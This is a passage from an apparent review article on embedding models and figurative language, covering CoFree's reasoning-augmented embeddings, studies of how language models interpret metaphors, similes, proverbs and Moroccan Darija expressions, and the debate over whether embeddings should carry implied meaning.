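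*Reasoning Quality Matters* (Gong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) found that adding written interpretations carelessly can be worse than adding none. Embedding training can damage a language model's ability to write, so that it produces empty, repetitive or incoherent text. Or the text may be fluent but too general or wrong, as when a model repeats the familiar error of matching words and confuses coral reefs with the Coral Reef Casino.

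Their system, CoFree, starts from an existing embedding model and trains it in two stages. The first stage teaches the model to write useful explanations again. An additional loss keeps its new vectors close to those of the original model, so that it doesn't lose what it already does well. In the second stage, the model writes several explanations for each query $q$, and training favours those that best separate a relevant document $d^+$ from an irrelevant one $d^-$. One of the two rewards is

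$$R = \mathrm{sim}(q, d^+) - \mathrm{sim}(q, d^-)$$

where each vector includes the written explanation. A vague explanation that raises both similarities from 0.6 and 0.5 to 0.7 and 0.6 earns nothing extra, since the difference is still 0.1. One that raises only the similarity to the relevant document earns 0.2. The other reward uses the same kind of difference, but the scores come from a separate reranker that compares the texts directly.

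The 4-billion-parameter version of CoFree scored 2.8 points higher on nDCG@10 than the Qwen3 model it started from, averaged over 22 retrieval datasets. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the explanations from that of further training. The datasets cover general search and search that requires reasoning, but not figurative language specifically, so it is unclear how much CoFree would gain on a test like IdioLink.

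Writing the reasoning down seems to matter. Chan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?*, built embedding models from four pairs of language models with up to 4 billion parameters. One model in each pair had extra training on reasoning problems whose answers a program can check. After identical contrastive training, the two embedding models from each pair differed by at most 0.19 points on a broad multilingual benchmark and 0.45 points on BRIGHT, which tests search that requires reasoning. The extra training appears to improve how a model works through a problem step by step, but an embedding model normally produces its vector without writing any steps.

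Written interpretation also slows search, because the system has to generate text for every query. It can interpret documents in advance, but without knowing what users will ask. For "Her lawyer is a shark", an explanation might mention aggression and leave out skill, so a later search for skilled lawyers might miss the sentence. Interpreting only the queries avoids most of the computation, but doesn't help when the figurative language is in the documents.

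### How well language models interpret figures of speech

A written interpretation can help only if the language model understands the text. *As Easy as Rocket Science* (Owers, Simpson and Lewis, 2026) compared embeddings and language models on Fig-QA, a collection of creative metaphors and similes. Each sentence comes with two literal paraphrases, one correct and one with the opposite meaning. For example, the paraphrases of "She's as gentle as a shark" are that she is vicious and that she is very gentle.

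A small Sentence-BERT model that used cosine similarity to choose between two paraphrases of a sentence was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. People were right 94.6% of the time on a smaller set from the same collection. When GPT-4o and the largest Llama 3.1 model were given the sentence and both paraphrases in a question, their accuracy on that smaller set did not differ significantly from people's. The sentences therefore contain enough information to choose the right meaning, but the small embedding model mostly failed to use it.

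Accuracy depended heavily on the form of the question. In another version, the researchers placed "In other words," or a similar phrase after the figurative sentence and measured which paraphrase the model assigned a higher probability. The largest Llama model was right only 74% of the time with the connecting phrase and 67% without it. Interpretation before embedding requires a model to produce the right meaning, which may be harder than choosing between two written ones.

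Negation caused particular trouble for the embeddings. For "This is as fun as stubbing your toe", the model had to choose between "It's very fun" and "It's not fun at all", which both repeat the word "fun". Owers and colleagues found a direction in the Sentence-BERT vectors that largely separated negated paraphrases from the rest. In the tenth of correct paraphrases at one end of this direction, 41% contained a negation, and the model chose correctly only 22% of the time. At the other end, none contained a negation, and it chose correctly 83% of the time. The vectors encoded negation, but the model didn't use it to match a simile with its meaning. The language models that answered questions also did worse on most similes that imply a negation, although they handled negation well in literal sentences.

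Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri (2025), in *Metaphor and Large Language Models*, doubt that high scores reflect an understanding of metaphor. They used five datasets to test how well seven open models decide whether one sentence follows from another. The best model, Qwen2.5 with 72 billion parameters, averaged 92.1% accuracy on the metaphorical sentences. When the researchers replaced these sentences with literal paraphrases, accuracy fell to 85.9%. If metaphor were the main difficulty, it should have risen. They conclude that shared words and sentence length affect the results more than metaphor does.

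The drop may also come from how the test was made, because a language model wrote the literal paraphrases and the researchers kept the original labels. If a paraphrase changed the meaning slightly, a correct answer could count as an error. The results on Fig-QA also suggest that creative metaphors are an obstacle for small models. All four models with 8 billion parameters or fewer did better on the literal versions, by 1.5 to 7.3 points, while the three larger models did better on the metaphors.

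Size made an even larger difference for proverbs. In *BRoverbs* (2025), Almeida, Bonás and Santos asked models to match 193 Brazilian proverbs with short stories that illustrate them, choosing from five options. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were right 97% of the time. Among the Qwen2.5 models, accuracy rose from 49% with 1.5 billion parameters to 59% with 3 billion, 83% with 7 billion and 93% with 14 billion. Several other models with 1 to 2.4 billion parameters, including some trained extensively on Portuguese, scored near the 20% expected from guessing.

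The wrong options were random, and the researchers revised some questions that commercial models had got wrong, so the highest scores may be slightly too high. These problems are too small to explain the differences between the small and large models. Small models are the most likely to get proverbs wrong, but a company that wanted to interpret millions of documents cheaply might choose one.

*Towards Figurative Language Understanding in Moroccan Darija* (R'baiti, Hmamouche and colleagues, 2026) presents 423 expressions and 1,801 sentences with figurative language in Darija, or Moroccan Arabic. For example, speakers say that someone has "dough in his belly" when they mean that he is evasive. The researchers asked 19 systems to translate the intended meaning into English, and another language model rated how well each translation preserved it, from 1 to 5. Its ratings agreed well with those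 of three native speakers (rank correlation 0.82).

| Model | Expression alone | Within a sentence | Expression alone, six examples | Within a sentence, six examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.13 | 3.82 | 3.75 | 4.28 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.96 | 3.68 | 3.84 | 4.23 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.67 | 3.18 | 3.39 | 3.89 |
| ALLaM, 7 billion | 1.85 | 2.55 | 2.45 | 3.08 |

Context and examples both helped these models. Context may have helped partly because the researchers had a language model write many of the sentences to fit an intended meaning, which may have made the clues clearer than in ordinary speech. Larger models didn't always translate better. One family improved steadily with size, but in another, the 13-billion-parameter version did worse in context than the 7-billion version.

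R'baiti and colleagues also had the models choose between a literal and a figurative translation, with erratic results. For expressions in sentences, providing six examples raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score from 58% to 98% but lowered Claude Opus 4.6's from 67% to 51%. Opus translated the same material well, so it probably had trouble with the answer format rather than the meaning. Several other models scored within a point or two of 50%, which is about what a model would score if it always gave the same answer letter.

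The scores in these studies probably understate what the strongest models can do in late 2026. Owers and colleagues and Almeida and colleagues tested models from 2024, and GPT-4.1 dates from 2025. Large models were already close to the top of these tests in English and Portuguese two years ago. Small models, less common languages and missing context are now likely to be the main limits on written interpretation.

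### Whether embeddings should carry intended meaning

Sun and colleagues argue that developers should make implied meaning an explicit goal of embedding models. They call for training examples with similar surface meaning but different implied meanings, and for tests that reward models for telling them apart. They consider instruction-following models a promising step, but don't expect them to become sensitive to stance or presupposition merely by following search instructions.

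There are two main arguments against this goal. One is that surface meaning is enough for many searches and recommendations, so the extra training and testing may not be worthwhile. The other is that a language model can interpret a text better when it reads it in full, so embeddings should stay fast and general, and interpretation should happen in a later step.

Sun and colleagues reply that the later step receives only what the embeddings select. If a search system passes on 60% of the relevant documents, even a perfect reader can't return more than 60% of them. Sharara and Abi Akl's results illustrate this limit in a task where a system had to pick the idiom used in a sentence from a list of 13,803. Embeddings combined with BM25 supplied the candidates, and a reranker then compared them with the sentence. The reranker put the right idiom first 88.5% of the time and in the top three 90.9%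 of the time, and the figure for the top five was no higher. Apparently the reranker had found nearly every right answer it received, and most of the errors came from the step before it.

The same experiment also supports the opposing view, because simple methods improved the selection without changing the embeddings. Adding BM25 raised the share of cases where the right idiom ranked first from 64.0% to 76.1%. BM25 works best when the text contains the idiom itself, as these sentences usually did, and has little to match when a document expresses the meaning in other words. A system can also pass more candidates to the reader, but each one gives it more to process.

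Training embeddings for intended meaning could also make them worse at general similarity. One way to avoid this is to store two vectors for each document, an ordinary one and another computed from a written interpretation. A search for everything about a tax could then use the first, and a search for people who mock it could use the second. This doubles the storage and requires a language model to interpret every document, but the ordinary vector preserves details that the interpretation leaves out.

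The case for richer embeddings is strongest where no later step corrects errors caused by the distances. In search, a language model can check the top 100 results and discard those that match only an idiom's literal meaning. Clustering, however, uses the distances to decide which texts are grouped together. A language model can label the finished groups, but a label won't separate sarcastic praise from sincere praise in the same group.
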